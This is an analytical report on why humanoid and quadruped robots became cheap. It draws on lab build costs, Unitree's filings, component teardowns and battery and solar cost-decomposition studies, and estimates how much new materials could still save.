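A robot built only once or a few times is the best test of whether robots must themselves be mass-produced to be cheap. If it is cheap, its builder's production volume can't be the reason. University laboratories have published the costs of several such humanoids. The costs below are the builders' own rough figures, collected by Shen, Ramos Salinas and colleagues (2026) in *Arcadian*, except for AGILOped's, which comes from its parts list.

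| Humanoid | Height | Weight | Actuators | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Humanoid Lite | 0.80 m | 16 kg | 22 | $4,300 |
| AGILOped | 1.10 m | 14.5 kg | 10 | $6,380 |
| Arcadian | 1.11 m to the shoulder | 20 kg | 19 | $6,800 |
| Duke Humanoid | 1.00 m | 30 kg | 10 | $16,000 |

AGILOped's ten actuators account for 85 percent of the cost of its parts. Everything else costs $930, including two drone batteries for $300 and a small computer for $35. Its designers printed most of the structure in plastic and used aluminium bars for the torso frame.

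Arcadian, from a University of Michigan team, uses ready-made actuators from the Chinese company Damiao and two DJI drone batteries. The team needed no custom motors, circuit boards or precision-machined parts. To strengthen the plastic legs, they paused the 3D printer halfway, inserted a water-jet-cut aluminium plate, and printed over it. They calculated that this made the shin 8.3 times stiffer than plastic alone. They printed the extra gears for the knees and ankles in carbon-fibre-reinforced nylon. These materials were all already on sale, and the saving came from avoiding machined metal. The Duke Humanoid, which has machined metal parts, costs more than twice as much, although it is also heavier.

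These robots can do less than a G1. AGILOped's arms have one joint each and no hands. Arcadian has walked across a laboratory, but it needed external cameras to measure its speed and height, and Shen and colleagues describe its walking as "not yet perfect". They have tested box carrying only in simulation. The AGILOped parts list also leaves out the cost of the builders' labour, which a company would have to pay.

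A laboratory that builds one robot still buys actuators from a factory that makes them for many customers, including other robot builders. The low cost of AGILOped and Arcadian therefore shows that a builder doesn't need production volume of its own to keep costs low, but it doesn't show that actuators would be as cheap if nobody else were building robots.

### What Unitree buys and what it makes

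Unitree's quadrupeds and humanoids share joint technology. People close to the company told Knuhtsen and colleagues that the H1 humanoid was essentially a quadruped standing on two legs. Unitree was therefore already making this kind of joint in volume before it had any humanoids to sell. The 7,136 quadrupeds it sold in 2024 had at least twelve driven joints each and needed about 86,000 actuators, while its roughly 410 humanoids needed fewer than 10,000. Even in 2025, when humanoid sales rose sharply, quadrupeds used more than twice as many actuators as humanoids did. The actuators differ in size and strength, but Unitree could use the same suppliers, test equipment and workers for a new humanoid joint.

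Making joints in-house also speeds up redesign. The same analysts estimate that Unitree can produce a sample of a new actuator within weeks, while a Western humanoid company that orders a custom motor and gearbox may wait three months or more. They also estimate that Unitree's motors can cost as little as 30 to 40 percent of the price of equivalent Western ones.

Unitree's "in-house" work consists of designing the motors, reducers and drive electronics, then assembling and testing the joints. According to Unitree, outside firms do much of the machining, plastic moulding and surface treatment, mount chips on circuit boards and wind wire for the motors. This contract work made up 3.8 percent of operating costs in the first nine months of 2025. Unitree also buys large quantities of finished parts, and breaks down its purchases for the same period as follows.

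| What Unitree bought, January to September 2025 | Share of purchases |
|---|---|
| Mechanical parts (machined, die-cast and plastic parts, fasteners) | 47.9% |
| Electronic components | 25.1% |
| Electrical items (wiring, batteries, lights) | 22.0% |
| Packaging | 2.3% |
| Auxiliary items (seals, thermal pads) | 1.7% |
| Basic materials (steel, aluminium, copper, non-metals) | 1.0% |

Unitree spent more than twice as much on boxes and crates as on raw metal and other basic materials. The 1 percent figure for basic materials understates their share of a robot's cost, because Unitree also pays indirectly for the metal and plastic in its mechanical parts. Those parts may include magnets, since one of Unitree's five largest suppliers in 2022 was a magnet company in Dongguan whose goods the prospectus lists as mechanical components. The figure is low because Unitree mostly buys shaped parts,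 whose price includes the supplier's machines, labour and profit as well as the metal.

Complete assemblies that Unitree buys from other companies, such as hands, lidars and cameras, account for about 14 to 18 percent of cost, according to its filings. Unitree depends on its suppliers' prices for these, though a large buyer can negotiate. In the first nine months of 2025, it bought 1,210 hands from one supplier for 17.2 million yuan, or about 14,200 yuan each. The supplier's five-fingered hand retails at 22,000 yuan, though sales tax and cheaper models may explain part of the difference.

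Unitree also gives some direct evidence that design changes saved money. Electronic components fell from 40 percent of its purchases in 2022 to 25 percent in 2025, partly because it had stockpiled chips in 2022 and partly because newer robots needed fewer electronic parts. The company removed connectors and modules that the robots didn't use, made the outer shell carry the load in place of a separate skeleton, and replaced many fasteners with parts that snap together. The shells use composites widely. Unitree doesn't name the composites or describe them as new, and load-bearing composite shells have been common in aircraft and cars for decades, so the company seems to have switched to an existing type of material rather than developed a new one.

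Unitree's factory contains little machinery. At the end of September 2025, the company's machines and equipment had originally cost 10.3 million yuan, about $1.5 million, and it rented all its buildings. It had made 24,823 robots in the previous nine months. Even if Unitree had spread the full cost of its machines over those robots alone, the share would have been about 415 yuan per robot, or roughly 3 percent of what a quadruped cost to make in 2025.

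So Unitree can't have saved much by spreading the cost of its own machines over more robots. Higher volume must have helped mainly in other ways, such as better terms from suppliers, fuller use of the suppliers' machines and more practice for assembly workers. Unitree told the Shanghai exchange that growing production gave it bargaining power over suppliers. But its prospectus describes the prices of its main materials as generally stable, which suggests that much of the saving came from using fewer or simpler parts, not from paying less for the same ones.

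### The cost of a G1, part by part

The China Post Securities teardown gives the most detailed public estimate of what a Chinese humanoid's parts cost. Wallstreetcn reports a parts total of about 41,600 yuan for the basic G1, which sold for 85,000 yuan with tax or 75,200 without.

| Part of a basic G1 | Estimated cost (yuan) |
|---|---|
| 14 small joints at 1,000 each | 14,000 |
| 9 large joints at 1,500 each | 13,500 |
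| Lidar | 3,840 |
| Depth camera | 1,869 |
| Everything else (battery, computer, frame, wiring) | about 8,400 |

The joints make up two thirds of the total and are its least certain part. The analysts could identify the bearings, camera and lidar by their makers' marks, but found no supplier's name on the motors or drive boards. Unitree had also removed the markings from the chips on those boards to make copying harder. The round figures of 1,000 and 1,500 yuan are therefore estimates, and if every joint cost a fifth less, the total would fall by 5,500 yuan, or 13 percent. The analysts added an estimated 3,000 yuan for assembly to reach a production cost of 44,600 yuan and a gross margin of 40.7 percent.

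Other figures suggest this is about right. The China Post analysts' margin for the cheapest programmable G1 implies a cost of about 54,600 yuan. Knuhtsen and colleagues questioned component makers and buyers and estimated that the parts cost $8,976, or a little over 60,000 yuan, for a G1 that sells for $27,300 before tax. Unitree's average production cost for all its humanoids in 2025 was 61,300 yuan. The estimates may not be fully independent, since both teams could compare their results with margins Unitree had already published. But an error large enough to change the overall conclusion, such as joints that really cost three times the estimate, would be hard to reconcile with the company's accounts.

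### Harmonic reducers and roller screws

Chinese suppliers have also made high-precision parts, such as harmonic reducers and roller screws, cheaper. This does little to explain Unitree's prices, because its joints use planetary reducers, but it matters more for humanoids that use the high-precision parts, such as Optimus. The China Post analysts expect that industrial humanoids that lift heavy loads will need roller screws or similar parts, because these can exert high force and hold their position.

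Public price records for these parts are poor. The best come from Leaderdrive, China's largest maker of harmonic reducers. A table in its July 2026 reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (绿的谐波, 2026) lists average prices for products that combine a reducer with a motor and electronics, but not for the reducers themselves. The table excludes sales to a related company.

| Leaderdrive's sales to outside customers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
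|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary actuators, average price (yuan) | 6,939 | 2,803 | 5,040 |
| Rotary actuators sold | 556 | 2,858 | 3,450 |
| Joint modules, average price (yuan) | 9,529 | 7,050 | 4,884 |
| Joint modules sold | 110 | 248 | 1,801 |
| Gross margin on joint modules | 31.4% | 27.4% | 32.7% |

The actuator prices fell and then rose because customers bought different models each year, so they are weak evidence of a trend. The average price of a joint module, however, fell by 49 percent in two years while the margin barely changed, so the average cost of making one also fell by about half, to roughly 3,300 yuan. A shift to smaller modules could account for some of that. A Leaderdrive module still costs more than twice as much to make as the China Post analysts estimate for a large G1 joint, which gives some idea of what Unitree saves with its simpler design.

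Harmonic reducers from the Chinese manufacturer Leaderdrive sometimes cost a third as much as those from the Japanese market leader, Harmonic Drive, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, although Harmonic Drive's are still more reliable. Leaderdrive forges its parts from steel bar. It makes a limited set of standard components in advance and combines them into more than a hundred models as orders arrive, so it can produce components in large batches even when each customer wants a different reducer.

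Roller screws are expensive largely because their hardened steel threads must be ground to an accuracy of a few thousandths of a millimetre. Traditionally, only a few German and Japanese companies have made machines that can do this. The company 绿的谐波 says that a German thread grinder costs 600,000 to 1 million euros, or about 5 to 8 million yuan, and that imported machines take one to two years to arrive. It now buys Chinese grinders for 1.5 to 2 million yuan each. It says these can grind the inside of a long nut two to four times as fast as imported machines, and that 80 percent of the parts pass inspection.

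If all of that is true, the grinder cost per nut falls to roughly a tenth. But Leaderdrive's controlling shareholders also control the company that makes the Chinese grinders, and Leaderdrive gave these figures to persuade the exchange that its purchases were fair. The machines also contain imported guide rails and measuring scales. Leaderdrive is still developing its roller screw business, so cheaper grinders cannot have done much to lower the price of robots already on sale.

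China's progress in precision parts is also uneven. The Body Problem cites a 2025 assessment by a US congressional commission that China still imports about 70 percent of its precision actuators and 90 percent of its ball screws, which are similar to roller screws but simpler. Unitree used planetary reducers and so avoided the parts that China found hardest to make.

### Robot volume and other industries' volume

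Comparing a small G1 joint with the actuator in AGILOped, which both weigh a little over half a kilogram, helps to separate the two kinds of volume. The AGILOped team paid $545, or about 3,700 yuan, for each actuator, while the G1 joint costs an estimated 1,000 yuan to make. At the AGILOped price, the G1's 23 joints would cost about 85,000 yuan instead of 27,500, and the robot's parts alone would cost more than Unitree charges for a finished G1.

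Mass production accounts for only part of that gap, because the $545 includes the supplier's profit. Sanrui's gross margin was about 60 percent in 2024. If AGILOped's supplier earned the same, the actuator would cost it about $220 (1,500 yuan) to make, which matches the China Post analysts' estimate for a large G1 joint. The supplier's actual margin isn't public, but this illustration suggests that Unitree may have saved more by not paying a supplier's markup than by making joints in larger numbers. Volume still mattered, because a company that sold only a few dozen robots a year could hardly have justified designing its own motors and reducers.

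The main cause of falling costs seems to have changed over time. Up to about 2021, the large savings came from the low-ratio joint and from parts that drone and electronics buyers had already made cheap, and Unitree could benefit from them without selling many robots. Both were in place well before the average production cost of its quadrupeds fell 39 percent between 2023 and 2025. That later fall came more from Unitree's own growth, which brought better production methods, simpler designs and stronger bargaining power with suppliers, and from changes in the mix of models it sold.

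## Did earlier materials discoveries make today's cheap parts possible?

The drone motors and batteries that kept early legged robots cheap both depend on materials that nobody could buy in 1980. The motors contain neodymium-iron-boron magnets, which two researchers discovered independently in 1982, and the batteries contain lithium-ion cells, which went on sale in 1991. Unitree could use existing components only because earlier discoveries had made them possible, which is the best argument for crediting materials with today's low robot prices.

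### A strong magnet without cobalt

In the 1970s the strongest permanent magnets were alloys of samarium and cobalt. About 90 percent of the world's cobalt came from Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), and civil unrest there helped push the price of cobalt up sixfold in the two years to 1979. Magnet prices rose with it. Coey (2020), in *Perspective and Prospects for Rare Earth Permanent Magnets*, credits the cobalt shortage with starting the international search that led to the neodymium magnet.

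John Croat was trying to develop strong, cheap magnets for car components at General Motors. According to Kyodo News PR Wire's *Dr. Croat's Research* (2023), he rapidly cooled molten alloys of iron and neodymium and tested the effect of adding silicon, carbon or boron. He found that adding boron produced a compound of two neodymium atoms, fourteen iron atoms and one boron atom, which is still the basis of all neodymium magnets.

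Masato Sagawa had the same idea in Japan while working for Fujitsu, which refused to let him pursue it. He wrote to the president of Sumitomo Special Metals, moved there, and completed his magnet in 1982. Sumitomo was mass-producing it within three years, according to Kobe University's *SAGAWA Masato* (2025). Sagawa made his magnets by sintering, which bonds a powder with heat and pressure. Sintered magnets are the strongest neodymium type, according to the European Patent Office's *Masato Sagawa*.

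The new magnet was stronger than samarium-cobalt, and cheaper because iron and neodymium are more abundant than the metals they replaced. It also resisted demagnetization in pieces only a few millimetres across, which allowed much smaller motors and disk drives (ASM International, 2023).

### Why stronger magnets allow smaller motors

Engineers compare magnets by their maximum energy product, which is twice the energy that a given volume of magnet can store in the field around it. Its theoretical limit is

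maximum energy product = μ₀M² ÷ 4

where M is the strength of the material's magnetization and μ₀ is a physical constant. Coey's figures give about 515 kilojoules per cubic metre for the neodymium compound and 48 for ferrite, the cheap ceramic magnet in many everyday products. Because the limit depends on the square of M, an elevenfold difference in energy means that the neodymium magnet's field is about 3.3 times as strong.

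The force on a wire in a motor is proportional to the magnetic field and to the current. If a designer replaced a robot's neodymium magnets with ferrite ones of the same size, each motor would need about 3.3 times the current to produce the same torque, and its windings would produce about eleven times the heat. The first G1s already overheated with neodymium magnets. The designer could instead make the motor about 3.3 times as long or 1.8 times as wide. A higher gear ratio would also restore the torque, but going from 6:1 to 20:1 would multiply the rotor's effective inertia at the joint by eleven. These figures are idealized, and better motor design can narrow the gap. Still, strong magnets, as well as good design, made the cheap low-ratio joint much easier to build.

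Neodymium magnets save money mainly by making other parts smaller. Coey estimates that the world produces about 140,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets and a million tonnes of ferrite magnets a year. Each group stores about half of the energy in new magnets, so a kilogram of rare-earth magnet stores about seven times as much energy as a kilogram of ferrite, but it costs about ten times as much. Robot makers pay the higher price because a smaller motor needs less copper and steel.

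### Magnet prices after the discovery

Neodymium's price fluctuated after 1982 rather than falling steadily. In 2011, when China dominated the supply, it reached about $550 per kilogram, and by 2018 it had settled at $70. Dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand the heat in an electric car's motor, reached $3,350 per kilogram. Dysprosium and a similar metal, terbium, made up only 5 percent of the heat-resistant magnets by weight but doubled the cost of their raw materials. Researchers responded by developing magnets with little or none of either metal, so materials research was still lowering costs three decades after the original discovery.

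China produced about 178,000 tonnes of neodymium magnets in 2019 (SMM, *China rare earth magnets production maintained stable growth in 2019*, 2020) and about 330,000 tonnes in 2025 (SMM, *2025 NdFeB Market*). SMM, which tracks metal markets, reports that magnet makers' profits shrank in 2025 as raw material prices swung sharply and customers kept demanding lower prices.

Even a large change in the price of neodymium would barely affect the cost of a robot. According to Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand*, a humanoid with more than 40 motors contains up to 2 to 4 kilograms of magnets, or at most about 100 grams per motor. At that rate, a quadruped's twelve motors would contain about 1.2 kilograms. Neodymium makes up about 27 percent of the magnetic compound by weight. Neodymium oxide, sold mixed with the oxide of a similar metal, praseodymium, cost about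 725 yuan per kilogram in about spring 2026, according to SMM's *Material Prices Hold Firm at Highs*. The neodymium in the quadruped would cost about 270 yuan.

If the price of neodymium had halved to this level between 2023 and 2025, the saving would have been about 270 yuan, or 3 percent of the 8,400-yuan fall in the unit cost of Unitree's quadrupeds over those years. A finished magnet costs more than the neodymium in it, but savings in pressing, heating and cutting magnets come from better manufacturing and don't need a new material.

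### A cost equation for batteries

Lithium-ion cells are a better test of the case for materials, because researchers have estimated how much of their fall in cost came from materials science. The price of cells per kilowatt-hour of storage has fallen by about 97 percent since 1991. Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, studied a large part of that fall with a cost equation, which calculates a product's cost from measurable features of its design, materials and factory. In simplified form, theirs is

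cost per kilowatt-hour = (materials + can and other hardware + factory costs) ÷ (energy per cell × share of cells that pass inspection)

Storing more energy in each cell lowers the cost per kilowatt-hour of everything else. If a cell stores twice as much energy in the same metal can, the can's cost per kilowatt-hour halves.

The full equation splits materials into the two electrodes (the cathode and anode), the liquid between them and several smaller parts, each with its own quantity, price and wastage. Factory costs per cell are proportional to plant size raised to the power −0.3, so they fall as the plant grows. A typical plant grew from 27 million to 120 million cells a year between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, and by this rule the growth alone cut factory costs per cell by 36 percent.

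The team calculated the cost of a cell at both dates and divided the difference among the variables. They had to choose how to divide it, and a smaller example makes that choice easier to see.

### Why a saving has no unique division

A hypothetical battery pack needs 8 kilograms of material per kilowatt-hour, at $50 per kilogram, plus $100 of factory costs, so it costs $500 per kilowatt-hour. Ten years later, better cells need 4 kilograms, the material costs $40 per kilogram, and a larger factory has cut factory costs to $50. The pack now costs $210 per kilowatt-hour, a saving of $290.

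The factory clearly accounts for $50 of the saving, because its costs are added to the rest. The other $240 comes from the material bill, which fell from $400 to $160. That bill is quantity multiplied by price, so how much of the $240 we attribute to each depends on which we change first.

| Order of the calculation | Saving from using less material | Saving from cheaper material |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity first, then price | $200 | $40 |
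| Price first, then quantity | $160 | $80 |

Both rows are correct. A price cut of $10 per kilogram saves $80 when the pack needs 8 kilograms, but only $40 when it needs 4. The start and end figures don't favour either order, and in practice both changes usually happen gradually and together.

Ziegler and colleagues use a formula that treats the changes as simultaneous. For a variable that multiplies the cost, such as quantity or price,

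saving = L × ln(old value ÷ new value)

where ln is the natural logarithm and L is a kind of average cost over the period:

L = (old cost − new cost) ÷ ln(old cost ÷ new cost)

For the material bill, L is $240 ÷ ln(2.5), or about $262. Using half as much material accounts for 262 × ln(2), or $182, and the lower price accounts for 262 × ln(1.25), or $58. Together they make up the full $240. The formula is exact if both variables changed at steady percentage rates throughout the ten years, and is otherwise an approximation.

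The next step is to link each variable to a broader cause. Suppose that research produced the better cells and that the factory's savings are economies of scale. The cheaper material could be due to either, since chemists may have found a cheaper recipe or the factory may have bought in bulk. Research explains 83 percent of the $290 saving if we credit it with all of the saving on material, while scale explains 63 percent if we credit that part to scale instead. The cost equation doesn't show how to divide the saving on material, so the analyst has to use other knowledge of the industry.

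### What made lithium-ion cells cheaper

Ziegler and colleagues applied this method to a common cylindrical cell, 18 millimetres wide and 65 millimetres long. They estimate that its production cost fell from about $810 to $210 per kilowatt-hour between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. The changes contributed to this fall as follows.

| Change in the cell or its production | Share of the cost fall |
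|---|---|
| More charge in the same volume | 38% |
| Cheaper cathode materials | 18% |
| Cheaper other materials and hardware | about 21% |
| Lower factory costs, including larger plants | 14% |
| Fuller use of the charge capacity | 9.5% |
| Less waste and fewer rejected cells | 2% |
| Larger electrode foils, which added cost | −2.5% |

When the causes are grouped more broadly, research and development accounts for 54 percent of the fall, economies of scale for 30 percent, and learning by doing for 2 percent. The remaining 14 percent comes from other causes, such as changes in metal prices. Learning by doing has a small share partly because the team counted only improvements from routine production and treated work on pilot production lines as research.

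Chemistry and materials science account for more than 90 percent of the fall in cost that came from research, and so for about half of the total fall. In an MIT article, Ziegler stresses that research remained the largest cause for about two decades after the cells came on the market.

Some of these figures rest on judgement. The team split the fall in the price of the main cathode material equally between research, scale and other causes because they couldn't separate the effects. When they tried extreme alternative splits, research nearly always remained the largest cause. The share for factory costs is much less certain and could be anywhere from 1 to 26 percent.

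The charge capacity of the cell's cathode rose by 81 percent. Ziegler and colleagues credit 90 percent of the capacity gain to chemistry and materials science, but they include the processing of materials in that category. The cathode material held only about 30 percent more charge per gram, partly because manufacturers had replaced some of the cobalt with nickel, manganese and aluminium. The rest of the gain came from fitting about 40 percent more cathode material into the same can, with the help of thinner foils, thicker electrode layers and better presses. Under the stricter definition of a new material that this report applies to robots, new materials would account for well under half of the gain.

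For a robot, however, cost per kilowatt-hour understates the value of better cells, because the robot has to carry its battery. *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, a 2020 study, finds considerably faster improvement when it counts energy density as well as cost per kilowatt-hour.

### How the balance shifted in solar panels

Research need not remain the main cause. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) applied the same method to solar panels, whose production cost fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012.

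| Change in the panel or its production | Share of the fall, 1980–2001 | Share of the fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% |
| Thinner wafers and less wasted silicon | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Fewer rejects | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in factory costs | −5% | 4% |

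Kavlak and colleagues attribute 59 percent of the fall in panel costs over the full period to research, 22 percent to economies of scale and 7 percent to learning by doing. Applying their rules to each period separately gives research a share of about 61 percent before 2001 and 43 percent afterwards, while the share for scale rises from 19 to 46 percent. But they describe scale as only "approaching" research in importance after 2001, so it is safest to treat the two as about equal in that period. The shift makes sense because a typical factory's yearly output grew from 1 megawatt of panels in 1980 to 13 in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012.

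All the panels in the study used crystalline silicon. Research made them cheaper by getting more electricity from this known material and wasting less silicon. Attributing a large share of the cost decline to research therefore doesn't prove that a new material was responsible.

The solar industry also benefited from another industry's production, much as robot makers benefited from drone production. Until the mid-2000s, it relied mainly on silicon wafers that computer chip makers had rejected. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that developments outside the solar industry contributed at most about 23 percent of the fall in solar costs.

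Results also depend heavily on how researchers write the cost equation. For 1980 to 2001, Gregory Nemet attributed 46 percent of the fall in costs to larger factories, while the later study by Kavlak and colleagues attributed 8 percent. Nemet assumed that all costs fell as factories grew, while Kavlak and colleagues applied that assumption only to costs other than materials.

### Do past discoveries explain the recent fall in robot costs?

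None of the company filings, teardowns or analysts' estimates in the earlier sections breaks down the fall in a robot's cost this way. Ziegler and colleagues call batteries and solar panels "only two examples" and ask for similar work on other technologies. To do this for a robot, researchers would need to compare the same model at two dates, including the quantity and price of the materials in each joint, the machining and assembly time, and the size of the suppliers' factories. Neither Unitree's accounts nor the China Post Securities teardown of the G1 provides such a comparison.

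Even without such a study, there is a strong argument that older materials discoveries don't explain the fall in robot costs since 2022. Neodymium magnets and lithium-ion cells are old discoveries that robot makers everywhere can buy, although China's export controls on magnets complicate this. They help explain why a robot can be cheap at all, but they were already on sale when Unitree's Laikago cost $45,000. In the cost equation, a variable with the same value at the start and end of a period contributes nothing to the change in cost, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

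This reply is convincing for magnets, because a robot contains so little neodymium. It is less certain for batteries, because cells may have kept improving after 2015, when the data of Ziegler and colleagues end. But a battery is a small part of a robot's cost, at most 10 percent for humanoids in McKinsey's range. If that share also applied to Unitree's average quadruped in 2023, its battery cost about 2,150 yuan. Halving that would explain about 13 percent of the fall in unit cost by 2025, and some of the saving would come from larger battery factories rather than better chemistry.

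Over a longer period, materials deserve much more credit for today's low costs. Without strong magnets and light batteries, there would hardly have been a large drone industry, and Ben Katz could not have started the Mini Cheetah's actuator from cheap drone parts. Those magnets and batteries would in turn have remained expensive without buyers of drones, phones and electric cars. Because discovery and volume multiplied each other's effect, like quantity and price in the hypothetical battery pack, there is no unique way to divide the credit between them.

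Robots also took a long time to benefit. Sumitomo needed only three years to mass-produce Sagawa's magnet, but Katz designed his actuator 36 years after the discovery. Part of the delay was because legged robots also needed better software and cheaper electronics. But magnets also improve slowly. Coey writes that each new magnetic material goes through decades of trial and error before it performs well, and Physics World reports that the hard part is optimizing a material and its production, which can take decades.

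## How much could a new material still save?

Neodymium magnets and lithium-ion cells made cheap robots possible, so it is reasonable to ask whether another material could do the same again. The most it could save directly depends on how much of the robot's cost is in the part it would change:

saving on the robot = the part's share of the cost × the fraction saved on the part

If a battery makes up 7.5 percent of a humanoid's bill of materials, a new chemistry that halved the battery's cost would cut the total bill by 3.75 percent (0.075 × 0.5).

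### The ceiling for each part

The 7.5 percent share is the midpoint of McKinsey's range for batteries. McKinsey gives the same range for the frame, so halving the frame's cost would also save 3.75 percent.

McKinsey does not list magnets separately, but there are two ways to estimate their share. Argus Media's *China's Lens to expand humanoid robot capacity* (2025) cites an industry estimate of 3.5 to 4 kilograms of rare-earth magnets per humanoid. At the spring 2026 price, the neodymium and praseodymium in 4 kilograms cost about 900 yuan. If finished magnets cost twice as much as those metals, they come to 1,800 yuan, or about 1 percent of a $30,000 bill. The other estimate comes from Unitree's supplier list, on which the Dongguan magnet company accounted for 3.2 percent of purchases in 2022. This is rough because Unitree may have bought other parts from that company and magnets from other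 suppliers. A 3 percent share is probably high for an expensive humanoid and about right for a cheap one.

The share for reducers is less certain. They are part of the actuators, which make up 40 to 60 percent of the bill. If actuators are 50 percent of the bill, reducers are about 17 percent of it if they account for a third of the actuators' cost, 10 percent if they account for a fifth, and 25 percent if they account for half.

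| Part | Share of the bill | Saving if the part's cost halves |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 7.5% | 3.75% |
| Frame | 7.5% | 3.75% |
| Magnets | about 3% | 1.5% |
| Reducers | about 17% (assumed) | 8.3% |

Four separate breakthroughs, each halving the cost of its part, would therefore save about 17 percent, cutting a $30,000 bill to about $24,800. McKinsey reports that the usual long-term target is below $20,000. By comparison, the average production cost of Unitree's quadrupeds fell by 39 percent in two years, with no identified new material.

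The maximum saving is also hard to reach, because a part costs much more than the material in it. MarketPublishers' *Global Humanoid Robots Metal Materials Market Growth 2026-2032*, a summary from a seller of market research, puts the average price of metals for humanoids at about $3,200 a tonne in 2025. The summary is weak evidence, but its figure is close to the price of ordinary aluminium. At that price, 30 kilograms of metal would cost $96, while the frame in a $30,000 bill of materials costs about $2,250. Nearly all of the frame's cost is in cutting, casting and finishing the metal, so a new frame material can save much money only if it is easier to shape.

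### Lighter frames

PEEK, a heat-resistant plastic, would replace some of the aluminium in a robot's frame and limbs. The best public record of its price in China comes from answers that Zhongyan (中研股份), a PEEK maker, gave the Shanghai Stock Exchange in June 2026. The company's average price fell from 322 yuan per kilogram in 2023 to 286 in 2025, and its unit cost fell by 18 percent to 160 yuan. Grades reinforced with glass or carbon fibre, or modified to resist wear, averaged 330 yuan. Aluminium at $3,200 a tonne costs about 22 yuan per kilogram, so PEEK would still be about seven times as expensive per kilogram even if Zhongyan sold it at cost.

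Zhongyan's costs fell mainly because Chinese chemical companies expanded production of fluoroketone, the ingredient that accounts for about half the cost of raw PEEK. Zhongyan paid 34 percent less for it in 2024 and another 3 percent less in 2025. Automating its production lines also reduced waste. PEEK is therefore getting cheaper in the same way as many robot parts, through larger factories and better processes.

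Western PEEK costs more. Victrex's *Interim Results 2026* (2026) puts the British company's average selling price at £69 per kilogram in the six months to March 2026. Without the expensive medical grades, the average was about £58, still nearly twice Zhongyan's price. Victrex has also struggled to expand production in China. It built a plant in Panjin to make 1,500 tonnes a year, but one of the final stages cannot handle that much. The company wrote down the plant by £60.6 million and expects to sell only about 100 tonnes from it in its 2026 financial year.

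Suppliers expect humanoids to use a great deal of PEEK. The plastics vendor LFT-G, in *The future of robotics*, assumes 10.5 kilograms per robot, which would be 30 percent of the weight of a Unitree G1. At Zhongyan's price for reinforced grades, this would cost about 3,500 yuan. Actual use is at an early stage. Victrex describes its work on humanoids as "emerging collaborations", although some industrial robots already use its PEEK in wear-resistant parts. Roland Berger considers the material ready for mass production but warns that its long-term durability in humanoids is unproven at scale. Testing may take years, since Zhongyan says customers usually need four to seven years to validate PEEK in a finished product.

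Magnesium alloys are the other main candidate for lighter frames, and they too would replace an existing material. Magnesium is a third lighter than aluminium, and manufacturers can cast it in moulds. Baowu Magnesium, a large Chinese producer, said that magnesium had become cheaper than aluminium, according to SMM. That removes the usual objection to lighter materials, which is their higher price, but magnesium corrodes easily and often needs a protective coating.

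Robot makers have begun to try magnesium alloy. Baowu and the Chinese company Estun have launched a robot with magnesium-alloy parts, according to SMM's *Baowu Magnesium Industry and Estun Launch Magnesium Alloy Robot*. Another supplier, Xinbo, had made moulds for magnesium robot parts by November 2025 and was about to send samples to robot makers, according to SMM's *Under the background of lightweighting, magnesium alloy lightweighting track achieves dual-line breakthroughs* (2025). These suppliers' announcements don't include a measured saving on a finished robot.

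Density alone exaggerates how much weight either material saves, because both bend more easily than aluminium. The bending stiffness of a flat panel is proportional to E × t³, where E is the stiffness of the material and t the thickness. To match an aluminium panel, a panel of a less stiff material has to be thicker, so its weight compared with the aluminium one is

weight ratio = (density ÷ aluminium's density) × (aluminium's E ÷ the material's E)^(1/3)

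The table applies this formula to typical values for each material. It assumes that magnesium costs the same per kilogram as aluminium.

| Material | Density (kg per litre) | Stiffness, E (gigapascals) | Weight of an equally stiff panel | Material cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 2.7 | 70 | 1.00 kg | 22 yuan |
| Magnesium alloy | 1.8 | 45 | 0.77 kg | 17 yuan |
| PEEK with 30% carbon fibre | 1.4 | 25 | 0.73 kg | 240 yuan |

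PEEK plastic is about half as dense as aluminium but makes the panel only 27 percent lighter. Magnesium saves almost as much weight at a small fraction of the cost. PEEK may still be worthwhile in gears, bearings and thin, complicated parts, because it resists wear and can be moulded, which replaces several machining steps. But factories can also mould much cheaper plastics or cast aluminium.

Researchers likewise promote lightweight materials mainly for performance. *The application progress and trends of composite materials in humanoid robots* (Xiong and Ni, 2026) recommends composites for their strength, stiffness relative to weight, and resistance to fatigue, corrosion and heat.

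### Gears that need less machining

Metallic glass has the best chance of lowering costs directly, because it could change how factories make the thin toothed ring that flexes inside a harmonic reducer. This alloy, cooled too fast for its atoms to form crystals, suits the ring because it can stretch further than steel without permanent damage. Factories can also cast it close to its final shape, which avoids much of the machining and heat treatment that make steel rings expensive.

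In 2016 Douglas Hofmann and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory cast flexible gear parts from metallic glass and ran them in working harmonic reducers. They projected that casting would cost far less than machining, but their tests showed only that the gears could work. The zirconium-based alloys they favoured cost more per kilogram than steel, and a cast part still has to meet tolerances of a few thousandths of a millimetre and survive millions of flexes without cracking. Metallic glass is already used in products such as sports equipment and phone parts, but it would be new to most robot gearboxes.

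If casting halved the cost of a humanoid's reducers, it would save about 8 percent of the bill, the largest saving in the ceiling table. But Unitree's robots would hardly benefit, since they use planetary reducers. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated savings of up to 80 percent from planetary reducers. Unless a robot needs the precision of harmonic gears, switching to planetary reducers can therefore save more than halving the cost of harmonic gears, and it requires no new material.

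### New magnets

The search for new magnets has attracted more attention than any other search for robot materials, largely because China dominates the magnet supply. But a new magnet can save little money directly, because magnets make up only about 3 percent of a robot's bill of materials.

One type of improved magnet contains little or none of the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium. Honda and Daido Steel introduced a magnet without them in a hybrid car's motor in 2016, so using one in a robot would be a substitution of an existing material. If heavy rare earths doubled the cost of a magnet's raw materials, as they did in the price spike after 2010, removing them from a humanoid with 4 kilograms of magnets would save about 900 yuan, less than half a percent of a $30,000 bill of materials.

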